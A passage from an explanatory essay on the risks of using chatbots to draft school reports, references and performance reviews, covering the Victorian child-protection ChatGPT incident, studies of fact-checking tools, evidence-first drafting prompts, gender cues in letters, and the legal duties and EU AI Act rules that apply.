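The doll in the toy passage existed, but the draft presented evidence of risk as evidence of good parenting. Thin evidence can't fully explain this error, because the worker had the case file and the finished report itself described what the father had done. The data-processing inequality limits how much information a draft can convey, but a draft can convey far less than that limit allows.

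The department's logs showed visits to ChatGPT's website but not the prompts or answers, so nobody outside the case can be sure what the worker typed. OVIC concluded that the worker had entered details of the case and that ChatGPT had failed to understand the context. The worker may instead have mentioned the toy in one request and the father's behaviour in another. These reports have a section on the family's strengths, where a worker might naturally mention toys. The prompt for that section could have included little detail even though the case file had much more. Either way, the worker and the manager both had enough information to spot the contradiction but missed it.

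The 2023 version of ChatGPT is several generations old. A current model given both facts would be much less likely to make this mistake. It would also be less likely to produce the American spellings and nonsensical sentences that helped reveal that the report was AI-written, so any remaining mistakes could be harder to find.

### A hundred other cases with signs of AI

Senior staff then reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year and found signs of ChatGPT in the documents of 100 of them, or about 13%. The signs included inaccurate information, American spelling, unusually sophisticated language and excessive praise. One document praised a woman's "unwavering dedication to the child's wellbeing". Another described a filthy home, down to the empty pizza boxes on the kitchen counters and the mildew creeping up the bathroom walls. A reader can't tell from the description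 whether a worker saw all of this on a visit or ChatGPT expanded a note that said "messy".

The 100 cases were flagged as suspicious, not confirmed as AI use or as errors. Reviewers often found it hard to tell ChatGPT's influence from poor work by the unit, and they sometimes disagreed. The true number of cases involving ChatGPT could be well below or above 100, depending on how often reviewers were wrong. To illustrate with invented rates, if they flagged 70% of the cases in which someone had used ChatGPT and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, the 100 flags would imply about 34 real cases. If they wrongly flagged only 2% of the others, the number would be about 124.

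The reviewers judged that none of the other cases had the same potential to distort the assessment of risk. OVIC read documents from nine of those cases and agreed.

The department also found that it knew little about its own staff's use of ChatGPT. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had visited ChatGPT's website between July and December 2023. In April 2024 the department's chief information officer emailed them asking for examples of constructive and safe use, and ten replied. The worker in the original case said they had used ChatGPT regularly for about a month, but colleagues indicated that the team had known about it for three or four months or longer. Surveys of teachers and managers are usually anonymous, which should make people more candid, but some respondents probably still hide use that their employer might punish.

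### The breach and the ban

Victoria's privacy law requires public bodies to take reasonable steps to make sure the personal information they collect, use or disclose is accurate, complete and up to date. OVIC found that the department had seriously breached this duty and its duty to keep personal information secure. The worker had probably given ChatGPT the names of people in the case, but denied it.

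Both findings were against the department rather than the worker. At the time of the incident, the department had general technology policies, online privacy training and a few briefings for managers that mentioned the risks of AI, but it had no specific rules for AI tools and hadn't trained frontline staff to use them. In October 2023 it issued guidance telling staff not to use AI for child protection queries. OVIC decided that guidance alone was too weak for such high-stakes work.

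OVIC ordered the department to tell child protection staff by 24 September 2024 that they must not use tools like ChatGPT in their official duties. By 5 November 2024, the department also had to block 15 named tools (including Claude, Gemini and Grammarly), scan regularly for new ones, and stop these staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot. Every six months from March 2025 to September 2026, it had to report to OVIC on how well the measures worked.

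The department accepted the breaches but called the case an "isolated incident" and said OVIC hadn't found that staff used AI to generate content for sensitive work. OVIC replied that it had found staff using AI this way.

The requirement to keep the blocks in place ended on 5 November 2026. Before then, the department could apply to relax them if it had strong evidence of better safeguards. OVIC's order gave no end date for the direction to staff not to use ChatGPT, so that direction didn't expire with the blocking requirement. OVIC's web page on the case dates from September 2024, so it's unclear whether the department has kept the blocks.

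### Errors from a full conversation

Social workers in Britain have had a related problem with AI transcription tools. A study of these tools, published in February 2026 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, drew on 39 social workers from 17 councils. In one case, a tool wrongly indicated that a person had suicidal thoughts.

Such a tool works from a whole conversation, so a shortage of notes can't explain the mistake. The social worker can catch it by remembering the meeting, but that gets harder as the days pass. A colleague who later relies on the record has no memory of the meeting, and might change the person's care because of something the person never said.

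Interviews can show that these errors occur, but not how often. Rickman found very few invented medical terms in AI summaries of care records, but those models worked from written descriptions. A tool that starts from speech can also make transcription errors.

### Why errors in ordinary evaluations stay hidden

The error in Victoria became public because a lawyer read the report critically before a hearing and the department told a regulator, which used its power to investigate and published its findings. School reports, references and performance reviews rarely get this kind of scrutiny.

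Ella's parents might notice that her report praises an experiment she missed. They would probably email the teacher, who would apologise and correct the report, and nobody else would hear about it. They are less likely to question the general praise for her practical work, and if they do, the teacher may not remember whether the chatbot wrote it.

References are even harder to check. An American applicant who has waived the right to read a letter can't correct it, and the admissions officer who reads it has never met the applicant. Employees read their performance reviews and have a strong reason to dispute false criticism, but those disputes usually stay inside the firm. An employee who gets credit for a colleague's project may keep quiet.

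A shortage of published cases would therefore be weak evidence that these documents are accurate. A school could learn more by checking a random sample of its own reports and asking each teacher for the basis of every factual statement. If one report in 20 contained a fabrication, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such report. The check would work best soon after the teachers sign the reports, while they can still tell which details they remembered themselves and which they first read in the draft.

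## Ways to keep a draft within the evidence

The most direct way to prevent errors during drafting is to give the model real observations and tell it not to add others. This is better than finding the errors in an audit of signed reports, which parents have already read.

### Start from dated observations

In evidence-first drafting, the evaluator writes short dated notes during the year. The model may only arrange them, ask for more or leave a gap. Suppose that Ella's teacher had kept five notes and typed this in June:

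> Write a report comment for Ella's parents (Year 8 science). Use only the notes below. You may reorder them, join them and correct the grammar. Do not add causes, trends, traits or examples. After each sentence, give the number of the note that supports it. If no note covers practical work or a next step, leave it out and ask me about it.
>
> 1. 14 October: 31 out of 40 in the test on particles.
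> 2. 20 January: correctly told her lab partner why ice melted faster on the metal block than on the wooden one.
> 3. 10 March: 29 out of 40 in the test on electricity.
> 4. 12 May: didn't answer when I asked her a question in class, then wrote the right answer in her book.
> 5. Grade for the year: B.

A model that followed these instructions might return:

> Ella earned a B in science this year (5). She scored 31 out of 40 in the October test on particles and 29 out of 40 in the March test on electricity (1, 3). In January she correctly explained to her lab partner why ice melted faster on a metal block than on a wooden one (2). In May she did not answer a question in class but then wrote the right answer in her book (4). [Did you assess any of Ella's practical work? What should she work on next?]

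This comment is duller than the original, but the teacher can defend every sentence. The teacher uses the numbers to check it quickly, then deletes them before the report goes home. Without the ban on trends, a model might add that Ella's marks "dipped slightly", although a two-mark gap between tests on different topics is not evidence of a decline.

American emergency departments have long worked this way without AI. Supervisors fill in *shift cards*, short assessments of a medical student's work on a shift, which the department later uses to write a joint letter. According to *The Emergency Medicine Group Standardized Letter of Evaluation as a Workplace-based Assessment*, 144 of 146 training programmes considered the cards important to that letter. On average, the programmes gave the cards a weight of 2.8 out of 3, compared with 2.4 for the letter-writers' own experience of the student.

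*AICoFe Demo* (Becerra, 2026) describes an AI tool that also starts from observations. It drafts feedback from marks and comments given by teachers and classmates. Three models each write a version from anonymised data, and the teacher composes the final text. The tool checks each draft's length, coherence and use of restricted terms, but a fabrication could pass these checks. Every draft must also contain strengths, areas for improvement and an action plan, so a model has to write about areas for improvement even when it receives no evidence of a weakness.

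A sample performance-review prompt in *The Stability Trap* (2026) has a similar flaw. The prompt requires the model to work from the data provided, but also to discuss the employee's readiness for future challenges, which records of past work may not show.

Models don't always follow a strict instruction to stay within the source. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined 2,044 sentences from summaries by models told to use only the passage they were given. About 15% of the sentences contradicted the passage or added something unsupported. The figure was 6% for GPT-5, 3% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. At a 6% error rate, about 31% of six-sentence comments would contain at least one such sentence, assuming errors are independent. This is only a rough guide, because newer models may do better and a summary isn't a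 school report.

Notes can also mislead. A teacher is more likely to write one about a pupil who sets fire to a paper towel than about a quiet one. And if a report mentions Ella's silence, her parents may conclude that it happens every week, even if the teacher recorded it only once. Keeping notes also takes time, though perhaps less than teachers fear. Three notes a year on each of 100 pupils, at 30 seconds each, would take two and a half hours.

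When the notes are vague, the model can ask about them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a similar tool for researchers who review papers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The model receives the review and the paper, and suggests that the reviewer make vague comments more specific and justify them. The reviewer still does the rewriting. For Ella, the same approach would turn a note such as "good practical work" into the question "Which practical, and what did she do well?" Nobody seems to have tested this on references or school reports.

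### Check each sentence against the notes

Software can also test whether the notes support each sentence of a finished draft. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a claim as supported if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document. A claim fails if the document contradicts it or doesn't confirm it. By this test, the original three-item note supports "grade B" but not "recorded her results accurately".

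The checkers that need the least computing power are small programs trained to recognise whether one statement follows from another. According to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), they can miss invented details that stay on the same topic as the source. This is a serious weakness here, because invented details about pupils are nearly always on topic.

Large language models usually do better, and some small specialised ones now match them. Si and colleagues compared checkers on 12 tasks using *macro-F1*, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims. GPT-4o scored 76.1, while GPT-5.2 and their own small model scored about the same, at 86.1 and 86.4. Checking about 1,200 claims cost $15.30 with GPT-5.2 and 10 cents with the small model. A school could run a model of that size on its own equipment, which would keep pupils' data on site.

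Ding and colleagues' results are less reassuring. The table shows how well several checkers found the unsupported sentences in their summaries.

| Checker | Unsupported sentences it caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reference pages | 72% | 75% |
| GPT-5 alone | 71% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 68% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 26% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21% | 90% |

The best checker missed 28% of the unsupported sentences, and a quarter of its flags were wrong. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the supported sentences. It had the advantage of checking against web pages that the human annotators had collected.

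If it performed equally well on 100 comments like Ella's original one, each with five unsupported statements out of 11, it would catch 360 of the 500 unsupported statements, miss 140, and wrongly flag about 30 of the 600 supported ones. It might do better in practice, because a three-item note is much easier to search than a news article.

MiniCheck caught only 26% here but scored 80.7 in Si and colleagues' comparison. The two studies used different texts and measures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap shows why a school shouldn't rely on a single advertised score. According to *Mycelium* (2026), a study of research on these checkers, a score reflects both the method and the benchmark. Test results on news summaries are weak evidence of how a checker will perform on report comments.

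Checkers are more useful if they approve only the easy cases and leave the rest for a person to review. Ding and colleagues call a sentence *explicitly supported* if the source implies it and contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in it. When GPT-5 with reference pages approved only sentences it placed in this category, it approved more than 60% of the sentences, and fewer than 4% of those it approved were unsupported. In Ella's original comment, only "grade B" and "quiet, hard-working" would clearly qualify, so the teacher would have to check almost everything else.

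### Why judgements are hard to check

The error rates in the table leave out many of the sentences that matter most in an evaluation. Before calculating the rates, Ding and colleagues removed sentences that had no factual content, had more than one reasonable reading, or needed outside knowledge to confirm. For example, one summary credited a golfer with winning the Masters when the article mentioned only the green jacket that its winners receive. About 9% of all sentences depended on outside knowledge in this way.

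The proportion is probably much higher in school reports. Whether a B supports "a sound grasp of the year's work" depends on what the tests covered and how the school sets its grades. Whether Ella's explanation about the ice supports "explains her ideas well" depends on how many good explanations a teacher should hear before generalising, which can't be settled from a note. "Pleasing" is an opinion, so the only thing to check is whether the teacher holds it. The evaluator can put the observation next to the judgement, so that software can check the observation and the reader can decide whether it justifies the judgement.

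Some checkers work without notes by having the model answer several times and treating disagreement as a sign of guessing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that this can't catch a model that is consistently wrong. If a model calls every quiet girl "kind", ten drafts of Ella's comment will all call her kind, and the checker will find no disagreement.

Consistent verdicts from a checker do not show that the verdicts are correct. In one test in *The Stability Trap*, models that judged career statements agreed completely on six of seven questions, including whether the tone was motivational, but their answers could still have been wrong.

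An entailment check also doesn't detect true statements that mislead. It might have passed the Victorian court report's praise for "age-appropriate toys", because the parents had provided a doll.

If the teacher remembers something that isn't in the notes, the checker will flag it. The teacher can then add a dated note and run the check again, which leaves a useful record if the memory is real. But a teacher in a hurry could add a note just to remove the warning.

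### Swap the name or hide the clues

Ella's teacher can look for stereotyped language by giving the model the same notes under the name "Jack" and comparing the drafts. One pair can't show that the model is biased, but it can help the teacher find words to question. If Ella's draft contains "kind" and Jack's contains "independent", and the notes support neither, the teacher should delete "kind" from Ella's. The comparison won't catch a fabrication that appears in both drafts.

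The teacher could instead leave the pupil's name and pronouns out of the notes and add them to the finished draft. This removes the most obvious clues, but the notes may still contain others, such as a place in the girls' football team, or stereotypes in the teacher's phrasing.

In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested how much gender information remains in human-written letters after such editing. They took 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology training programme, replaced the names with neutral markers, and changed all other male terms to their female equivalents, such as "he" to "she" and "father" to "mother". They then trained three language models to predict whether each letter was about a man or a woman.

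Alexander and colleagues report accuracy of up to 68%, but 69% of the letters were about men, so a program that always answered "man" would have done slightly better. In the detailed results, the three models were right 61% to 63% of the time. A fairer measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates for women's and men's letters. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored 55% to 57%. The best model recognised 74% of the men's letters but only 40% of the women's. The edited letters contained some information about gender, but these models could extract very little of it.

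The researchers next masked the words that seemed most revealing and retrained the models. These included "delightful", "humanitarian" and "children" for women, and "military", "combat" and "humble" for men. The best model's balanced accuracy fell only from 57% to 56%. Llama 2's fell to 50% while its overall accuracy rose to 69%, which suggests that it was labelling every letter as a man's. All three models are old, and a current one might detect clues that they missed.

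Masking also destroys information, such as service as a combat medic, that an applicant would want the committee to know. It leaves gaps that break sentences, and Alexander and colleagues consider the result more suitable for machines than for human readers. Asking whether evidence supports a word makes more sense. If Ella spent a lunch hour helping a classmate redo a failed experiment, her teacher should describe that, even if people write about kindness more often in girls' reports.

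### Forms that ask for particular facts

A well-designed form gives the writer less space to fill. UCAS now divides its reference into three sections. The first describes the school and can be the same for every applicant. The second covers circumstances that have affected the applicant's education, such as illness or bereavement, which the school needs the applicant's consent to include. The third is for other information relevant to the course, in "short, clear, factual statements". UCAS suggests including assessment scores, performance in particular projects or whether the applicant is the strongest in their year group. It stresses that the maximum length is not a target and expects most references to be shorter.

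This gives a referee less reason to ask a chatbot for a full page. But it doesn't stop anyone from making up a short claim, and a false one such as "strongest in the year group at practical work" would do more damage than vague praise. No published study seems to have tested whether references became more accurate after the change.

*A 30-year History of the Emergency Medicine Standardized Letter of Evaluation* (Hegarty, Hegarty and colleagues, 2025) traces the development of the standardised letter used in American emergency medicine. Directors of training programmes introduced it in 1995 because ordinary letters were long and hard to compare. Writers rate particular skills, compare the student with others and add a short narrative. In 2012 the directors renamed it a letter of *evaluation*, because it wasn't necessarily meant to recommend anyone, and limited the narrative to 250 words. An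 online version in 2016 stopped writers from altering the form, and the 2022 version added a question about the sources of information they had used.

Earlier research cited by Hegarty and colleagues found that selection committees interpreted the standardised letter faster than a narrative one and agreed more about it. Agreement among readers is useful, but it doesn't show that two supervisors would rate the same student alike. Outside medicine, *The Standardized Letter of Recommendation* (Liu, Minsky and colleagues, 2007) reported satisfactory reliability for a form with seven rating scales. The form's ratings of knowledge and analytical skills best predicted who was selected for an internship, but they may not predict who would do well in it.

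Few studies have compared emergency medicine letters with later performance, and most were small. But in national data presented in 2025, applicants with stronger letters tended to get better ratings during training and were more likely to finish it.

The form hasn't stopped grade inflation. Mannix, Beardsley and colleagues (2024) collected figures from 264 programmes for *Emergency Medicine Clerkship Grading Scheme, Grade, and Rank-List Distribution*.

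| Position on the form | Students placed there | Expected if writers followed the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 17.6% | 10% |
| Rest of the top third | 36.5% | 23.3% |
| Middle third | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Bottom third | 11.8% | 33.3% |

More than half of the students were therefore in the "top third", and the distribution had hardly changed since 2016–17.

Ratings of particular qualities cluster near the top too. *Variability in Standardized Letters of Evaluation* (Gore, Hegarty and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,687 letters. Among writers at hospitals that train emergency doctors, 1.4% used either of the bottom two of five ratings for dependability and work ethic, while 50% gave the top one. At other hospitals 71% gave the top rating, though this group wrote only 161 of the letters and may have taught different students.

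Changing the form can help a little. According to Hegarty and colleagues, ratings became less lenient when the online form started each scale at its midpoint and showed a warning if the writer chose an extreme. They also cite evidence of sex and racial bias in some of the ratings, so replacing prose with numbers doesn't remove prejudice.

In *Attitudes towards and impact of letters of recommendation for anesthesiology residency applicants*, 64% of respondents preferred narrative letters, and some valued them for describing how the writer knew the applicant. A form could ask for that directly. Ratings can also be more specific than the evidence supports, even when no AI is involved. For example, a supervisor might tick "top 10%" for a student after working only two shifts with them.

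### Write less, or decline

An evaluator with almost no evidence can write just two or three accurate sentences. This does Ella very little harm, because her report doesn't compete with anyone else's and her parents miss only what would have been invented. Her parents may be disappointed if her other teachers write 100 words each. A school could avoid this by setting a maximum length instead of a target and telling parents that a short comment doesn't mean a poor year.

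An applicant for a university place or a job can lose much more. UCAS promises that applicants won't suffer if the section on personal circumstances is empty, but it doesn't promise this for the section on suitability for the course. If a referee ticks that section's "no information to enter" box, universities can see that the school supplied nothing. UCAS advises schools to tick it only if they have nothing to add, and thinks they will probably find something to say about each applicant.

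The economics PhD admissions data also suggest that frankness can hurt an applicant, and faculty in the West Virginia experiment rated ChatGPT's letters above the real ones. An applicant whose referee writes three honest sentences may therefore lose a place to one whose referee fills a page with guesses.

Hegarty and colleagues describe two studies of what happens to students with honest but unflattering evaluations. In one, students with lower ratings were more likely to miss out on a training place, though some still got one. The other found that following the rating rules probably didn't increase a student's risk of missing out. Readers may treat a low rating as a warning if they rarely see one, so the effect of an honest rating depends heavily on how other writers rate their students. Similarly, the first referee to write a short letter probably puts the applicant at a disadvantage. A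 length limit for all letters would avoid this, so universities and employers are better placed than referees to solve the problem.

Declining early can be kinder than sending a weak letter if the applicant has time to ask someone who knows them better. But some applicants have nobody better to ask, especially at large schools where each counsellor looks after hundreds of pupils. If referees refused whenever they had little evidence, these applicants would be at a disadvantage because their schools have too few staff.

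A referee who has too little evidence can sometimes collect more instead of refusing to write the reference. A lecturer who knows only a student's final mark could read the student's best essay and spend 20 minutes discussing it with them. The letter could then describe how the student defended the essay's argument. Anything the student said about work elsewhere should appear as the student's account.

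## Legal duties and the case for disclosure

Anyone who signs an AI-drafted evaluation has the same legal duties as someone who wrote every word. Most of these duties are older than chatbots and protect the person being evaluated from false criticism. They offer less protection to a reader who relies on false praise, and they rarely require the evaluator to disclose the use of AI.

### Careless references in England

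The leading English case on references is *Spring (A.P.) v Guardian Assurance Plc and Others*, which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided in 1994. A new chief executive had dismissed Spring, a sales manager, without explanation. When Spring tried to sell insurance for another company, Guardian gave a reference calling him "a man of little or no integrity" who could not be regarded as honest. That company and two others that received the same reference turned him down.

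Debra Lee-Moore, the compliance officer who compiled the reference, relied mainly on what three colleagues told her. The trial judge found that she had reported it accurately and hadn't been negligent. But two of the colleagues, though sincere, had made their accusations without investigating thoroughly. An investigation would have shown that Spring hadn't acted dishonestly.

The Lords ruled in Spring's favour. According to XpertHR's *Negligence*, they held that an employer must take reasonable care in compiling a reference or obtaining the information behind it, and that the person it describes can claim damages if they lose money because the employer failed to do so. Lord Keith dissented on public policy grounds, fearing that referees would stop writing frankly.

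A referee who relies on a chatbot is in a weaker position than Lee-Moore. Her informants had at least dealt with Spring or his customers, while a chatbot that expands a three-word note has had no contact with the subject. If the chatbot added a false criticism and the referee passed it on, blaming the software would be closer to admitting carelessness than to offering a defence. No English court seems to have decided such a case yet.

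Accuracy may not be enough either. The Law Gazette's *Employment law* describes a later ruling against an employer whose reference was true but unfair because it revealed complaints that the employee had never heard about. A drafting tool with access to personnel records could cause the same problem by including an old complaint that nobody had discussed with the employee.

*Spring* is of little use to Ella, because a wrong sentence in a Year 8 report is unlikely to cost her money. It also doesn't help a reader who believed false praise. An employer who hired someone because of an invented achievement might rely on *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), which made people liable in some circumstances for losses others suffered by relying on their careless statements. The employer would still have to show that the referee had accepted responsibility for the statement and that relying on it caused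 the loss.

### Defamation and false praise in the United States

American law gives referees more protection. To win a defamation claim, the subject of a reference generally has to prove that the referee made a false and damaging statement of fact to someone else, and was at least negligent about whether it was true. A sincere opinion usually doesn't count. A manager who writes that an employee "could be better organised" is probably safe, but a chatbot might turn this into "missed four deadlines in the spring", a statement of fact that could expose the manager to a claim if it is false.

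Most states also recognise a *qualified privilege* for references. It protects damaging statements that a referee makes in good faith to someone with a legitimate interest in them, such as a prospective employer. The details vary, but under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), an influential summary of American law, referees lose the privilege if they know a statement is false or recklessly disregard whether it is true.

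It's unclear whether signing an unread draft is reckless in this sense. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a case about a public official, the US Supreme Court said that failing to investigate wasn't enough to show recklessness, and that the speaker must have had serious doubts about the statement. A referee who never read the accusation could truthfully say they had no doubts about it. But the Court added that a speaker would struggle to prove good faith if they had imagined the story or based it entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call. A referee who knows that chatbots invent details, and sends a chatbot's accusations without reading them, is in much the same position as someone who relies on such a call.

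False praise rarely leads to a defamation claim, because it doesn't damage the subject's reputation. But in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), the California Supreme Court allowed a pupil to sue over it. School officials had warmly recommended a former employee without mentioning accusations of sexual misconduct, and the pupil alleged that he had assaulted her at his next school. The court held that referees must not misrepresent someone's qualifications or character when doing so creates a substantial and foreseeable risk of physical injury to others. An AI draft could meet that test if it glosses over a safeguarding concern, but not if it only invents a remark about a tidy results table.

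### Accuracy, access and correction

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights over data about them without requiring them to prove loss. The UK has a very similar version. Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Article 15 lets people get a copy of the data about them, and Article 16 lets them have mistakes corrected. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice decided that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, so these rights can apply to written judgements as well as to names and marks.

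If Ella's report praises her for recording results accurately when she lost the table, her parents can ask the school to correct it. They would have more trouble challenging "pleasing", because it is an opinion the teacher may sincerely hold. The school is responsible for the data whichever tool produced the sentence. Victoria's privacy regulator took a similar approach when it found that the department, rather than the child protection worker, had breached the state's accuracy rule.

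A request for access may also uncover what the teacher typed into the chatbot. If the school's chatbot account has kept the prompt, the words "grade B, quiet, hard-working" are information about Ella too, and the school would probably have to hand them over. Her parents could then see how much the chatbot had added. They wouldn't know what the teacher remembered, but they would know which sentences to ask about. The school may have no copy of the prompt if the teacher used a personal account or deleted the conversation.

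### The confidential reference exemption

In the UK, Schedule 2 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* exempts confidential references from people's right to see their personal data. The exemption covers references for education, training, employment, voluntary work, appointment to an office or a service the person will provide. It applies whether the applicant asks the organisation that wrote the reference or the one that received it.

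The exemption removes an applicant's right to read the reference, but not the duty to keep it accurate or the applicant's right to have mistakes corrected. A court can order the referee to produce the reference during a lawsuit, but few people would sue without already suspecting that something in it was wrong.

Confidentiality encourages candour, but it prevents the person most likely to notice a fabrication from checking the reference. The applicant knows whether they led a project or merely worked on it, but the referee may not remember and the employer has no way of knowing. Before AI, false details usually came from referees inventing or misremembering them. A chatbot can now add one that neither the referee nor the applicant has thought about, and if the reference is confidential, that false detail can reach the employer without the applicant finding out.

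References don't have to be confidential. UCAS tells referees that university applicants can ask for a copy of their reference. An employer could let staff read the factual part of a reference while keeping the referee's opinion confidential.

### Does the EU AI Act cover drafting tools?

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on *high-risk* systems, including those for the uses listed in its Annex III. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current text. In education, the list covers systems for deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive and detecting cheating in tests. In employment, it covers recruitment, decisions about promotion, dismissal and terms of work, and monitoring or evaluating performance. The list doesn't mention school reports or references by name.

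The answer depends on what the *provider*, the company behind the tool, intends it for. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement can't change that purpose, so a company can't avoid the rules just by telling managers to check the output. The Commission published this draft for consultation in May, and the guidelines aren't binding.

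The table applies the draft to several tools. The second, fourth and fifth rows are the Commission's examples, and the other two are inferences from its reasoning.

| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Words a report comment after the teacher has settled the grade | Probably not | It doesn't help decide the grade |
| Writes end-of-unit reports with grades, strengths and weaknesses | Yes | Teachers also use the reports to decide final grades |
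| Drafts a performance review from six months of records | Probably | It evaluates the employee's performance |
| Polishes a promotion report that a manager has finished | No | It improves completed human work without changing the outcome |
| Compiles attendance records into a monthly report | No | It prepares information without judging anyone |

The last two tools benefit from exceptions in Article 6(3) of the Act. One exception is for a *preparatory task*, which the Commission interprets narrowly to cover work such as indexing, searching and organising information. If a system produces a specific evaluation of a person, its output is already part of the assessment, even if a manager later edits the draft.

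None of the exceptions applies to *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate things like someone's work, behaviour or reliability. This makes it even harder to exempt a tool that reads an employee's records and drafts an assessment of their year's work. The Commission's promotion-report example differs because managers decide on the recommendation, write the reasons and choose the rating before they use AI. The tool then clarifies the language and flags wording that may be biased, and the managers check the result. A firm that let AI write the reasons first couldn't rely on that example.

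References are harder to classify. The Commission interprets "evaluate candidates" broadly enough to include qualitative judgements that appreciably influence recruitment, and references are meant to provide such judgements. But it excludes tools that help candidates tailor their own CVs, because candidates use them outside the employer's control. A referee's drafting tool is also outside the employer's control, although the referee is supposed to judge the candidate rather than promote them.

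General chatbots are usually outside Annex III because their providers don't intend them for these uses. But an employer who set one up to evaluate staff could take on a provider's responsibilities, because Article 25 treats an organisation that gives a system a new high-risk purpose as its provider.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the same date. Article 26, as the EU adopted it in 2024, will require employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and organisations to tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them. Neither duty requires anyone to tell a new employer who later reads the review that such a system was used.

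### The narrow duty to label text

Article 50 of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires some organisations to label AI-generated text, but only text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2026), text isn't published if only specific people in a closed group can read it, as with professional correspondence and internal company documents. School reports, references and performance reviews are therefore almost always outside this duty.

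Public text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission expects the reviewer to have relevant knowledge, examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar or giving quick approval isn't enough, and the exception no longer applies if AI changes the substance afterwards. The law doesn't require schools and employers to use this standard, but they could adopt it as their own definition of "checked". Under that definition, a headteacher who only skimmed 300 comments for spelling mistakes wouldn't have checked them.

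Article 50 also requires providers to add machine-readable marks to what their tools generate. Providers of tools already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A mark might eventually help a university recognise an AI-written reference, but it could disappear when the referee rewrites the text, and it wouldn't show whether the referee had any evidence.

### What official guidance recommends

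The AI Act doesn't apply to schools in England. The Department for Education tells teachers there to be transparent about using AI and to always check its results, according to the BBC's *Teachers can use AI to save time on marking, new guidance says*. The guidance allows AI for low-stakes marking, such as quizzes and homework, and for "routine" letters to parents. The department's training materials give a letter about head lice as an example.

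Permission to automate a letter about head lice doesn't obviously extend to reports, because the letter can go to every family unchanged, while a report makes claims about one child. The advice to be transparent and check the results makes sense for both, but "transparent" could mean a line under every comment, a paragraph in the school's AI policy or an honest answer when a parent asks. BCS, the professional body for IT, told the BBC that teachers would want to know exactly how they should tell parents about their use of AI.

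Common Sense Media advises against generating progress reports with AI, and puts them in the same high-stakes group as behaviour plans and plans for pupils with disabilities. It says that teachers who use AI for them anyway should apply extra scrutiny, and that schools should give inexperienced teachers more oversight. It objects that the tools have too little information, but this objection is weaker when the tool receives a year of dated notes. A blanket ban is easier to enforce than a rule about the quality of notes, but it would also stop a careful teacher from turning good notes into readable sentences.

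Some employers have made their own rules. JPMorgan, for example, lets managers use its chatbot to draft reviews but not to choose scores. Such a rule limits how managers use the tool, but it doesn't show the employee or a later reader what the manager observed.

### Is it enough to stand behind every sentence?

Perhaps an evaluator needn't disclose anything if they *adopt* every sentence, meaning that they have checked it against their own evidence and would be willing to defend it. Parents read a report to learn what the teacher thinks and knows, and a sentence the teacher has properly checked gives them that. The teacher also vouches for the text by signing it. Similarly, a manager who dictates notes to an assistant doesn't usually say who typed the letter.

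Adoption also avoids punishing honesty, because the evaluator has no embarrassing fact to hide. But a reader can't tell which sentences the teacher checked and which the teacher only glanced at. Evaluators may also miss errors in a draft they have honestly tried to check, as the doctors who edited patient messages did. Adoption doesn't help Ella challenge a sentence either, because she still doesn't know what evidence the teacher would offer for it.

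Adoption is a sensible minimum for the person who signs, and a school can enforce it by asking teachers to justify a sample of their comments. Parents and universities can't easily do this, so they have to trust that the signer has checked the comments.

### Would a label help the reader?

A label such as "I drafted this comment with AI" gives readers a fact they probably couldn't work out themselves. Some parents care about this because they want to know whether the teacher took the trouble to write about their child. The people described also have an interest in knowing that their information went to an outside company.

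However, the more people use AI, the less useful the label is as a warning about accuracy. Suppose that 40% of AI-drafted comments contain an unsupported statement, compared with 10% of comments that teachers write unaided. (Both figures are invented.) If 30% of teachers use AI, a parent without a label to go by should think a comment has a 19% chance of containing an unsupported statement. A label raises this to 40%. If 95% of teachers use AI, the chance is already 38.5% without a label, so the label hardly changes it.

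Ella's parents also can't tell from the label which sentences to question. They might distrust the correct B as much as the unfounded praise for practical work. The label may even give the teacher an excuse to blame the software.

A labelling rule is hard to enforce because most readers are poor at recognising AI text and detectors make mistakes. It also gives evaluators a reason to hide their use of AI, because readers tend to trust them somewhat less when they disclose it. In a reference, some of that distrust may extend to the applicant, who didn't choose the tool and may not know it was used. If two referees both use chatbots and only one admits it, that referee's applicant is probably worse off.

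A general notice from the school avoids most of this. It could tell all parents at the start of the year which tools teachers may use for reports, what information about pupils goes into them and who checks the result. No teacher would then lose trust for being the only one to disclose using AI. The notice wouldn't tell Ella's parents whether AI had drafted her comment, so her teacher should still answer truthfully if they ask, because a false denial would be a lie and much worse than leaving out a label.

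### Telling the reader what the evaluator observed

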